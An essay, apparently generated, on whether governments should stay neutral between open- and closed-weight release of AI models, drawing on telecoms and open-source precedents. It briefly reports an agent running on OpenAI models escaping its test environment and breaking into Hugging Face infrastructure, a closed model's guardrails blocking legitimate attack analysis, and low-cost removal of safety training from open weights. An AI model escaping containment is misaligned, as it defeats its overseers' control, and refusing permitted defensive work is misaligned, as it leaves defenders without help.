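# Should governments stay neutral between open and closed release of advanced AI models?

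## Open and closed release, and why the best degree of openness is unknown

The developer of an advanced AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, put its files online for anyone to download, or do something in between. Governments must decide whether to favour one form of release, restrict one, or stay neutral. Nobody knows which degree of openness leaves society best off, and much of the policy disagreement is about how to act without knowing this.

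### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which determines how those numbers combine, they are enough to run it. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads the finished weights avoids that cost and pays only for the computers to run them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that the developer or its partners run.

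A user of a closed model sends requests to someone else's servers and gets answers back. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on private machines, so sensitive data stays in-house. AT&T, the US telecoms company, now runs about a quarter of its AI use on open models and cites cost and control over its data, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. Researchers with the weights can also inspect and alter the model's internal computation, which some work on interpretability (the study of how a network arrives at its outputs) requires. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data they choose, and share the altered copy. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but the developer supervises it.

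Downloaded weights also keep working whatever the developer or its government later decides. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department order in 2026 forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Both were hosted, so users had no copy they could keep running.

The developer gives up control of the model in exchange for these benefits. It cannot see who is using the weights or for what, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to an account. It also cannot force an update. A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but a developer that has released the weights can only post a corrected version and hope that people install it. Finally, it cannot take the model back, because anyone who saved a copy still has it. Hugging Face, where developers post most open models, can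 delete the files, and Bengio and colleagues think such removals are a real barrier to casual misusers.

Releasing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. A company that hosts its model can filter content and check accounts, but once someone downloads the weights, the only safeguard left is the behaviour trained into them, which further training can undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. It also cites a team that removed protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service. Closed release therefore doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold, though the company can shut such a service down. Licence terms do little to make up for lost safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points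 to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

### The scale between closed and open

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may use for any purpose. Most of the differences that matter for policy lie between these extremes. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) divides the licences that come with published weights into permissive ones, which let anyone use, modify and resell the model, and custom ones, which add conditions. The custom licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires a firm that sells the model as a service to get a separate agreement once the firm's revenue passes $20 million. Nvidia goes further and publishes much, but not all, of the training data for its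 Nemotron models. At the most open end, *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) presents six models of up to 375 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), together with everything used to make them.

| Point on the scale | What outsiders get | Current example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service | Answers, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Anthropic's Claude Fable models |
| Weights, custom licence | The model itself, with conditions on some uses or users | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
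| Weights, permissive licence | The model itself, with almost no conditions | Google's Gemma 4 |
| Weights and part of the data | The model and much of what it learned from | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |
| Full release | Weights, training data, code, logs and intermediate versions | K2-Horizon |

People often loosely call everything below the first row "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences, asks that users be free to use, study, modify and share a system. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the initiative's definition accepts detailed information about the training data in place of the data itself. Few developers provide even that information. A comparison of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found none that did. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI,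 calls weights without data "open distribution".

The dispute over terms matters in practice because removing a model's safeguards requires only the weights, while reproducing the model or checking how its training data shaped its behaviour also requires the data and code. Releasing the weights therefore probably creates most of the added danger, but some of the benefits depend on releasing the rest.

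A developer can also change how open a model is over time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes how the company released GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave wider access through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

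In late 2026 the strongest models are closed. Mozilla counted four closed models at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of capability tests, on 1 September, followed by four open ones. Anthropic offers Claude only as a service. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed but released the weights of two smaller ones in August 2025, and Google sells access to Gemini but gives Gemma away. The companies that regularly release large open models are mostly Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Meta publishes weights under a custom licence, and the French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

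The biggest Chinese open models are generally much larger than the biggest American ones. A Hugging Face study, summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), tracked the biggest open model of each month from January to July 2026. The Chinese models ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion parameters, while the biggest original American model had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months.

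### Openness as an optimum

The socially optimal degree of openness is the one at which benefits minus harms, counted over everyone affected, are greatest. If d is a point on the scale, B(d) the total benefit at that point and H(d) the total harm, it is the d that maximises

W(d) = B(d) − H(d).

Writing this down settles little, but it rules out some simple arguments. The best degree of openness depends on how total benefits and total harms change from one degree to the next, so a long list of benefits isn't enough to show that more openness is better, nor is a grave risk enough to show that less is. There is also a jump between hosted access and downloadable weights, so nobody can increase openness gradually and stop when the harms start to exceed the benefits.

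"Everyone affected" includes people in other countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses that the risks of published weights cross borders. The benefits do too, so a government that counts only its own citizens can reach a different conclusion about the best degree of openness from the same facts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists help to rival states as one of the risks of open models for someone who puts US national security first. Someone who puts worldwide research first would count some of that help as a benefit.

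*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) turns part of the problem into a formal model. One piece of it tracks the gap in capability between sophisticated adversaries and defenders:

gap = starting gap + q_S · X_S − (q_D + η · n) · X_D

X_S is 1 once adversaries have the capability and 0 before that, and X_D is defined the same way for defenders. The direct gains to adversaries and defenders are q_S and q_D. The term n is how widely the release reaches defenders, and η is how much their wider participation adds. Suppose, for illustration, that q_S is 5 and q_D is 3. Once both sides have the AI model, adversaries have gained ground if η · n is below 2 and lost ground if it is above 2. Two people who agree about what an AI model can do can therefore still disagree about publishing it, because they differ over η. The welfare total in the same paper also depends on the social cost of a catastrophe,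 which anyone using the formula has to supply.

### The quantities one would have to know

At least six quantities go into the sum: added misuse, added defence, innovation by others, competition, concentration of power, and lost investment.

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds beyond what closed models, older models and other tools already make possible. Estimates of this risk are mostly guesswork, though they include some measurements. Laboratory tests can show what a model does after someone has tampered with it. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned its own open models as an attacker would and reported that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. It is much harder to say how much extra fraud, hacking or worse follows in the world. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools, and *Open Technical Problems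 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk as unclear. Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. More research will only partly help, because a developer that publishes weights also gives up the usage records needed to count misuse.

There are individual cases of open models helping defenders, but no overall count. After an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a proprietary model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work. American Action Forum recounts that the company then switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai and ran it in-house, which also kept the sensitive data inside the company. This case shows that the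 benefit is real, but not how often defenders need open weights or how often attackers benefit from the same ones.

Researchers can measure how much others build on open models, but they have to estimate what that work is worth. Developers have made more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Hugging Face figures in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That count may overstate the amount of useful innovation, because 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of all downloads. Özcan and colleagues found few direct studies of economic value, so they drew on neighbouring fields. They cite an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy and another that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but neither estimate is about AI models.

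The best numbers are on competition. A study cited by American Action Forum found that proprietary models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and estimated that shifting demand to open models could have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. The prices are measured, but the estimated saving holds only to the extent that open models would have done the same job. A developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData gives some reason for caution, since open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Much of what customers save is also money that closed developers no longer receive, so a good part of the saving may cancel out when gains and losses are added up across everyone affected.

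According to CSET, when customers save money by using open models instead of paying for closed ones, developers lose that revenue and have less reason to invest in expensive research. Nobody in this literature estimates the size of this effect, so it remains a guess.

It is unclear even whether more openness concentrates power or spreads it. Market shares can be counted, but their meaning is disputed. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market's traffic. This could mean that power is spreading beyond a few American firms, but Landay, speaking of models that are merely downloadable, reads it as "Same concentration of power, different flag". Smith and colleagues add that limited access to computing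 power keeps influence with a few actors even when code and models are open.

### Why the answer changes with the model, the capability and the year

Even accurate values for all six quantities would apply to only one model at one time. Among the ten most downloaded open text models of July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Publishing everything about the smallest models seems easy to defend. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five models of at most 2.7 billion parameters, with data, code and 1,707 intermediate versions, so that academic laboratories can study how models learn. The largest open models are far more capable but need costly hardware, which Tse and colleagues expect to limit most direct misuse to well-resourced actors. That protection is partial because a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone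 else.

The balance of benefit and risk also varies between capabilities of a single model. Translating minority languages is useful and poses little obvious danger, while finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Developers can sometimes separate beneficial capabilities from dangerous ones by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues rate among the most durable defences. But a user can still supply the missing information when running the model.

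The risk from publishing a model's weights can fall or rise over time. If an equivalent capability is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, one more release adds little risk, so weights that were dangerous to publish one year may be harmless the next. How quickly that happens depends on how far open models trail closed ones. But small additions from successive releases can build up into a large total, and published weights stay available while people find better ways to modify them. Any judgment about how open releases should be therefore applies only to the time when it is made. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved.

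Supporters of neutrality argue that a government that cannot identify the best degree of openness should favour neither open nor closed release, though they mean different things by "neutral". Supporters of open release argue that it benefits research, competition and the spread of power enough that governments should protect or promote it. Supporters of restriction argue that the weights of the most capable models should stay closed until their developers have shown that the risks are manageable, because no one can undo a release.

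## What it means for a government to be neutral

A government can be neutral between open and closed models in at least four senses, and a rule that is neutral in one sense can heavily favor one kind of model in another.

Under hands-off neutrality, the state leaves the release decision to developers and neither restricts nor subsidises either form of release. The Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, took this position in *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), a submission to the NTIA, and saw no evidence of risks specific to open models. Formal neutrality means that the same legal text applies to open and closed models. Neutrality of effect means that the rules burden or help open and closed developers equally in practice. Under risk-based neutrality, legal duties depend on a model's measured capability or harm, not on how its developer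 releases it.

People easily shift from one of these senses to another. In *Public Interest Comment*, also written for the NTIA, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argue that the law should punish harmful uses of AI, whichever kind of model the offender used. They compare AI with electricity, where governments license electricians and set product standards but don't expect power stations to stop people from burning their houses down. Such a law is formally neutral. Yet the comment ends by recommending a default of "openness and support" for open models, which favours one side if the support goes beyond leaving developers alone. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did something similar in a letter to a House of Lords committee, quoted in PYMNTS's *Battle Lines Being Drawn Between Open- and Closed-Source Goals for AI Regulation*. It asked for open-source development to stay unregulated,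 but also appealed to long-standing policies that support open source.

### Three rules under the four senses

Suppose a government is considering three rules that would apply to every developer. Rule (a) requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Rule (b) requires them to monitor users and cut off those who misuse the model. Rule (c) offers them a research subsidy.

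| Sense of neutrality | (a) Test before release | (b) Monitor users, cut off misusers | (c) Subsidy for every developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-off | Fails if a bad result bars release; arguable if the developer still decides | Fails: developers can no longer choose to publish weights | Fails: the state subsidises both forms |
| Formal | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Of effect | Depends on what testing costs each side | Fails: a developer that has published weights cannot comply | Depends on the form of the money and its conditions |
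| Risk-based | Passes if the duty starts at a capability threshold | The trigger can pass in the same way, but the duty still assumes a hosted service | Does not apply: a subsidy is not a duty |

Rule (b) does not mention openness, but it works as a ban on open weights. A company that hosts its model can comply by keeping logs and closing accounts. A developer that has published its weights can do this for its own hosted service but not for downloaded copies, so the only sure way to comply is not to publish them.

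Exempting open developers would break formal neutrality without producing neutrality of effect, because closed developers would then carry the whole cost of monitoring, and some could escape it by publishing their weights. It might be better to require a result, such as keeping serious misuse below some level, and let each developer decide how to achieve it. But a published model, once stripped of its safeguards, may do more harm than the hosted version. If it does, a government cannot equalise both the burdens on the two developers and the harm it allows from their models. It has to choose one, and much of the disagreement about "neutral" rules is about this choice.

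How a risk-based rule treats open and closed release also depends on what it measures. A capability threshold treats the hosted and published versions of a model alike, while a threshold based on expected harm will probably apply to the published version first, even though the rule has no provision about release.

The other two rules have smaller versions of the same problem. Rule (a) probably requires more work from open developers, even though the legal wording is the same for everyone. Before publishing weights, an open developer has to find problems that a closed developer could still fix after release, and should also test the model with its refusals removed by fine-tuning. Under rule (c), equal cash grants help both sides, whereas tax relief on profits does more for firms that sell access.

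### Technology neutrality in earlier law

Telecommunications regulators faced the question of how to define neutrality two decades ago. European countries used to have separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks. Once the networks went digital, several of them could carry the same service, and officials feared that the old rules would keep competitors out. In 2002 the EU therefore made technological neutrality one of five principles for regulating the sector (Kamecke and Körber, 2008, *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications*). It asked national regulators for rules that neither impose a particular technology nor discriminate in its favour. In the same passage, it allowed proportionate steps to promote specific services, such as digital television, so the principle had exceptions from the start.

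It also had several meanings. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that its advocates used the term in divergent senses, and Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, later separated three:

- A regulator can set a performance standard, such as a limit on radio interference, and let companies choose how to meet it. This is the nearest relative of risk-based neutrality.
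- It can apply the same principles to every technology, which is close to formal neutrality.
- It can refuse to steer the market towards a structure it prefers, which is close to hands-off neutrality. European regulators did the opposite in the 1990s, when they imposed the GSM standard for mobile phones to create a common market in handsets.

Maxwell and Bourreau generally favor performance standards, but think they are poorly suited to cases where compliance is hard to verify and failure would be very harmful, as in nuclear safety. The most capable AI models may also fit this description, because tests before release cannot show everything that people will later get a model to do.

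The clearest failure of neutral wording that Kamecke and Körber describe comes from the European Commission's list of markets that might need regulation. One entry covered "metallic loops", the copper lines that run to customers' premises, and the Commission deleted "metallic" to make the entry neutral. The word had identified the network that former state monopolies had inherited, a bottleneck that was the reason to regulate. It had never expressed a preference for copper. Without it, the entry covered much more, although nobody had shown that the same problem existed elsewhere.

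A similar dispute arose over VDSL, a faster form of broadband that Deutsche Telekom began installing in 2005. Opponents of an exemption for VDSL said that it did much the same job as older broadband, so neutrality required applying the existing access rules to it. Kamecke and Körber thought that applying those rules would discourage competitors from investing in alternatives and so make VDSL the de facto standard, which neutrality was meant to prevent. The Commission sided with the opponents of the exemption.

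They conclude that only an economic analysis of a rule's effects can show whether it is neutral, and that identical treatment can itself distort competition. This is the best argument in the telecoms literature for judging neutrality by effect. It doesn't settle disputes, though, because they also allow goals such as public security to justify unequal effects, and someone has to weigh those goals. They also switch to a different sense of neutrality when they add that less regulation serves the principle best.

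Other critics doubted that neutral drafting could work. Koops (2006) argues in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* that abstract wording survives technical change but can leave people unsure what the law requires of them now. Koops recommends mixing abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. According to *On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, neutral law in British identity policy failed to deal with abrupt changes such as zero-knowledge systems, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.

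The most developed critique of technology-neutral law comes from copyright. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Greenberg argues in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* that such drafting often defeats its own purpose, and Linford (2016) sets out the four problems behind this claim in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*. Legislators cannot predict what harm an old rule will do when courts apply it to a new technology. Broad wording often leaves it unclear whether the law applies, and Congress is slow to clarify it because it believes that a neutral law needs no updating. Judges also differ in what they compare. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems' designs differed. Finally, a neutral text can protect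 incumbents by holding new businesses to rules built around old ones.

Rule (b) has this last defect. Whoever drafts it assumes a hosted service, with accounts that can be monitored and closed, but the neutral wording applies the rule to models that have no host as well.

Greenberg would instead write laws for known technologies, keep them neutral within each category, and let courts and agencies decide where an innovation belongs. For AI, this might mean one set of duties for hosted models and another for downloadable ones. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's diagnosis but objects that having many narrow categories creates many unclear boundaries. Chilson and Whitehair likewise think a legal line between open and closed models would be arbitrary in most cases. They are right that openness has many degrees, but whether anyone can download the weights is fairly clear-cut, and they suggest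 much the same test for descriptive purposes.

### The dispute over open-source software

The closest precedent for the AI question is the early-2000s debate over whether governments should prefer open-source software. *Government's Role in Promoting Open Source Software*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS with support from GitHub, counts 669 government initiatives between 1999 and 2022, peaking at 58 in 2003. Procurement policies were the most common kind, and the mandatory ones failed most often, though the researchers caution that failed bills are easier to find than failed administrative plans.

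Some governments strongly favoured open-source software. The Brazilian city of Amparo passed a law in 2001 requiring its administration to prefer it. Venezuela announced that all software written for the government must be licensed under the GPL, which obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms.

In *Government Preferences for Promoting Open-Source Software*, a paper funded by Microsoft, Evans and Reddy (2003) argued against such preferences on economic grounds. They held that a government should intervene only if there is a significant market failure and it has a remedy that costs less than the failure. They thought software met neither condition, because output had grown quickly, quality-adjusted prices had fallen, and market leaders had lost their positions to competitors. If open-source software was better for some purpose, they argued, buyers would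 choose it without government help.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Stanford, had argued that a government that used alternatives to Windows would enlarge the market for them. More programmers would then write for those systems, and other users would benefit. Windows was a serious target, since Microsoft had 93% of new operating-system shipments for single-user computers in 2000. Evans and Reddy considered the competition argument one of the most promising for the other side, but rejected it for several reasons:

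- Anyone may distribute open-source code, so competition pushes its price down to the cost of distribution and support. Government purchases would therefore do little to fund development.
- No single government bought enough desktop systems to change the market much.
- People benefit from using the same system as others, so moving a large customer to Linux would take something away from the remaining Windows users.

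The point about purchases is the strongest. The point about shared systems is too broad, because it counts against almost any challenger to a dominant product.

Schmidt and Schnitzer's *Public Subsidies for Open Source?* (2003) can be used to argue for government support of open source. It identifies three features of software markets that may cause market failure: large economies of scale, the great importance of innovation, and strong network effects combined with switching costs. This partly meets the first of the two conditions, but a supporter still has to show that favouring open source would fix the failure. Evans and Reddy, however, cite a draft of the paper as consistent with their view that banning proprietary software would generally leave consumers worse off.

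Switching costs also support a different argument, based on the government's own interests as a customer. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Why open source software matters for government and civic tech* (2016) argues that governments underestimate the cost of depending on one vendor because they adopt software bit by bit, cannot foresee their later needs, and bargain badly. Open source reduces that dependence, which is a good reason to buy it even without evidence that the whole industry is failing. The legal scholar Jyh-An Lee, quoted in Asay's *The open source governmental adoption wave* (2007), defended the narrower claim that a government may reasonably choose open source when two systems are equally suitable.

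Later economists doubted both government preferences and a hands-off policy. VoxEU's *Should governments promote open source software* describes a model by von Engelhardt and Maurer in which a mix of open and closed firms does best. If every firm sells the same shared code, none can beat its rivals by writing more of it, so they all write less. In the model, software output peaks when roughly 15% to 20% of companies use open-source methods. Markets can get stuck with only one form. Where both survive, the model predicts too many open-source firms, because sharing code works like a cartel and makes them more profitable. The article therefore calls procurement preferences "poorly motivated", but says that public funding of open code may often raise welfare. The percentages come from a theory of software firms and give no guidance on the right share of open AI models. But with AI too, a hands-off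 policy can lead to too much or too little openness, and so can a preference that a government adopts to correct it.

Courts also sometimes enforced equal treatment. *Choice in government software procurement* (Sieverding, 2008) describes decisions that struck down laws preferring open-source software, largely on grounds of equal protection and non-discrimination.

But a government that needs software cannot stay out of the market entirely, because it has to buy something. Lessig asked why it should support closed code when open code was as good. Evans and Reddy did not consider a purchase on the merits to be an intervention. They cite the German parliament's 2002 decision to put Linux on about 150 servers and Windows on 5,000 desktops, a choice much like one a business might make. Buying on the merits is a workable rule for AI too, provided that the merits include the future costs of dependence.

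### Where AI models differ from software

Evans and Reddy's two conditions are still a sensible test for AI, but they may give a different answer than they did for open-source code. The paper lists pollution as a standard market failure, because firms ignore the harm they do to others, but does not apply the idea to open-source code. Misuse of published weights is a harm of this kind, since it falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. The size of that harm is unknown, and a government would still have to show that its remedy did more good than harm.

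Governments are also considering a wider range of policies for AI than in the procurement dispute, where the alternative to neutrality was to favour open source. With AI, they may also restrict open release. In a well-known software precedent from the 1990s, the US government classed encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, until legal challenges and the spread of strong encryption abroad led President Clinton to take commercial products off the munitions list. Chilson and Whitehair argue that model weights, like the encryption code in one of those legal challenges, are speech that the US Constitution protects.

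Open weights also offer less transparency than open code. A skilled programmer can read source code, find a hidden function and remove it, which Evans and Reddy conceded was an advantage of open source. Nobody can read a model's weights like this, so the security argument that German officials made for Linux is weaker for AI. The officials' worry about depending on a single supplier applies more directly to hosted models, as Anthropic's customers found when two of its models went offline in 2026.

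Another difference is that many contributors can build open-source software piece by piece, whereas a leading AI model usually comes from one organisation that pays for an enormous training run. Public money could therefore matter more for AI models. But buying access to an open model may do little for its developer, because any cloud company can host the same weights and charge less. Moonshot AI tries to address this by requiring larger hosting firms to sign a separate agreement with it.

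A subsidy such as rule (c) also raises the question of who may use the results. Evans and Reddy opposed public funding for GPL software because firms could not build it into proprietary products. They preferred to let researchers commercialise their work or, failing that, to have them release it under licences that allow any use. If a government required the AI research it funded to be released under such licences, closed developers could use the results as freely as open ones, but every funded developer would have to publish.

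## The case for neutrality

Few people who want governments to stay out of the choice between open and closed models call their position neutrality. Thierer (2024) comes closest in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, a response to the NTIA's request for public comment on how to treat open weights. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the best amount of openness is unclear, that no formula can get it "just right", and that the government should practise "technological agnosticism". The Reason Foundation and the Abundance Institute, a non-profit for which Chilson and Whitehair wrote, sent the agency comments that also opposed rules for open models. All three organisations support hands-off neutrality on release. American Action Forum, writing in 2026, when many American companies already used Chinese open models, is closer to risk-based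 neutrality. It wants governments to use evidence to manage the risks of capable models, and to leave room for both open and closed models.

### What regulators cannot know

A good release decision depends on what customers will pay for, what outsiders would build with the weights, how the developer will recover its costs, and how well it can secure the model. This knowledge is spread among many people, and some of it doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Gulker, Purnell and Sill (2024), in *Comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, the Reason Foundation's full submission, argue that users and outside developers find uses that a room full of brilliant people would miss. In the early days of mp3 files, companies assumed that listeners would want to own their music, but it was streaming that changed the industry. They expect similar surprises from open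 models, for example when a small group of scientists adapts one to give more weight to part of its field's literature.

Gulker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rules that would require openness. Apple has built successful products on a fairly closed system, and a mandate would rule out that approach for AI. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) shows in theory how such a mandate could backfire. In its two-period model, forcing an established developer to be fully open stops it from keeping a business customer in the second period, which can raise welfare in that period. But the rule can also lower welfare in the first period, and the paper calls the result an "openness trap" if that loss is larger than the later gain. A regulator would have to know the size of both effects before imposing the rule.

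Chilson and Whitehair ask whether a regulator can gather enough information, compared with the market, to do better by intervening than by not intervening. There is some evidence that the market responds to relevant information. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a finding that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace move with their relative prices and capabilities.

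But those signals come from customers. Someone who loses money to a scammer using a downloaded model isn't a customer of its developer, so the loss doesn't show up in the developer's sales (the market-failure problem). The developer may never hear of it, because once it publishes the weights it has no record of how people use the copies they download. The knowledge argument is therefore much stronger on the benefits of openness than on the harms.

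Governments also have national security data that developers lack, as Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*. The paper came out of a meeting held by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and its 18 signatories include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories think companies know the technology better and react faster, but can be short-sighted under competitive pressure, while governments are often slow and open to capture by special interests. They suggest trying arrangements that use both, such as an independent foundation that sets the standard for release, or compulsory insurance that gives insurers a reason to police risky behaviour.

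### A mix as a hedge

If nobody knows whether open or closed release will be better, keeping both available gives some protection against a wrong guess. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, wants regulators to preserve "a healthy mix of open and proprietary models", mainly for cyber defence. Billions of devices need protection from phishing and intrusion, and a subscription at $200 a month can't provide it on that scale. Open models running locally may be the only affordable way to protect them. American Action Forum argues for a "diverse" supply of models, partly because restricting Chinese models would leave American buyers with fewer alternatives to the dominant closed developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also concludes that the United States needs both open and closed models.

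The hedge works only if open and closed models fail in different circumstances, and they seem to. Hugging Face needed an open model when a closed one refused to analyse an attack, and customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lost access when the US government ordered Anthropic to take the models offline. Hosting a model also helps its developer detect misuse. According to Stout, Anthropic found that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could count the exchanges because the requests went through its servers.

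*Open or closed AI?* (Jaipragas, 2026) argues that smaller countries should avoid picking a side early, because the United States and China have both shown they are willing to cut other countries off from their best models. This is neutrality about which models to adopt, and it is compatible with almost any view of how the United States or China should regulate its own developers.

A hedge also has to limit the loss when one bet goes wrong, and a mix of open and closed models does this less reliably than an investment portfolio. An investor who puts only half their money into a bad share loses half as much. But if a model's weights would let a small group cause a catastrophe, publishing that one model is enough, and keeping ten others closed does not reduce the damage. A mix therefore protects well against losing the benefits of either form of release, but poorly against a severe harm that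 requires only one release. How much regret it avoids depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the mistake.

The hedging argument also doesn't show that governments should be hands-off, because developers left alone may not supply a mix. In Von Engelhardt and Maurer's model of the software industry, some markets got stuck with a single form. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American companies release open models as voluntary one-offs, so other businesses can't plan around them. Leading laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security, and the paper proposes that Congress grant it to those that publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. Someone who values the mix as insurance could support this, but it is an intervention in favour of openness.

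### How quickly the rules would age

Another argument is that a law written around the form of release will soon be out of date. In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a comment written for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2024) warned that fixed definitions of openness would tie regulation to one moment in a fast-moving field. Bateman and colleagues expected the number and variety of models to grow rapidly, and said that commercial value might move from the models to chips, data or applications. They also noted that each further release may matter less if capable open models become common.

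The 2024 comments show how quickly such claims become outdated. On 26 March, Gulker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen a fully operational open model with modifications and applications by third parties. The next day, Chilson and Whitehair told the same agency that their institute was building several tools on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. Today, Qwen alone has well over 100,000 derivatives. Companies also switch between open and closed release. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Meta, the company most closely identified with open weights, shipped its first closed model in April 2026, after OpenAI had released open ones.

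Chilson and Whitehair would instead base the law on kinds of harm that change slowly, such as physical injury, damage to property, fraud and unjust discrimination. Courts have long experience with these harms and can apply the same principles however the technology changes.

This is a good argument against permanent lists and crude size thresholds. A 2023 executive order covered models with "at least tens of billions of parameters", and some open models now have more than two trillion. It is a weaker argument against a narrow rule on publishing weights. A rule that applies to each release, not to the company, would still work after Meta's change of strategy. Publication is also special for the same reason as in 2024, which is that anyone can copy the files and nobody can recall them. The dangerous models will change each year, which is a reason to give the rule an expiry date. Neutral wording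 can also become outdated, as Greenberg found in copyright law.

In a 2024 comment, Stout suggests a way to handle change, borrowed from Hurwitz and Manne, who describe regulation as a process of discovery. Regulators would start by accepting that they might be wrong, say in advance what they expect their data to show, and revise the rules as results come in. This method doesn't require neutrality, since an agency could review a restriction on open weights in the same way. The starting point still matters, because mistakes in either direction may be hard to undo. A later rule can't retrieve weights that a developer has already published. Thierer quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, who fears that regulation could also have permanent effects if it leaves frontier AI in the hands of a few companies.

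### What firms would lobby for

A policy that favours one form of release benefits the firms that use that form, so they have a reason to lobby for it. Stout's 2024 comment draws on the economists Salop and Scheffman, who showed that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, either in the market or through legislation. A licence requirement for publishing weights would raise costs for open developers but cost closed developers little. A large open developer could probably afford the lawyers, but the people Thierer worries about, who work from "dorm rooms and dining tables", could not. By 2026 Stout was making the same point about Chinese models, arguing that a ban on open weights would give a handful of American firms a legally protected market.

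Interested parties already argue on both sides. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) praises open models for spreading AI through factories, hospitals and farms. Nvidia sells the chips that many of those users would need. In *America can't afford to restrict open-source AI models* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Aaron Ginn, who runs a company that manages AI data centres, calls the choice between open and closed a false one and opposes requiring federal permission to publish weights. On the other side, Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, a view Stout disputes. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but a government can expect self-interested advice whichever side it favours.

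It is less clear that neutrality would reduce the lobbying. Neutral laws have thresholds, definitions and exemptions, and firms can lobby over each. The monitoring rule discussed earlier doesn't mention open weights, yet a closed developer that got it passed would eliminate its open competitors.

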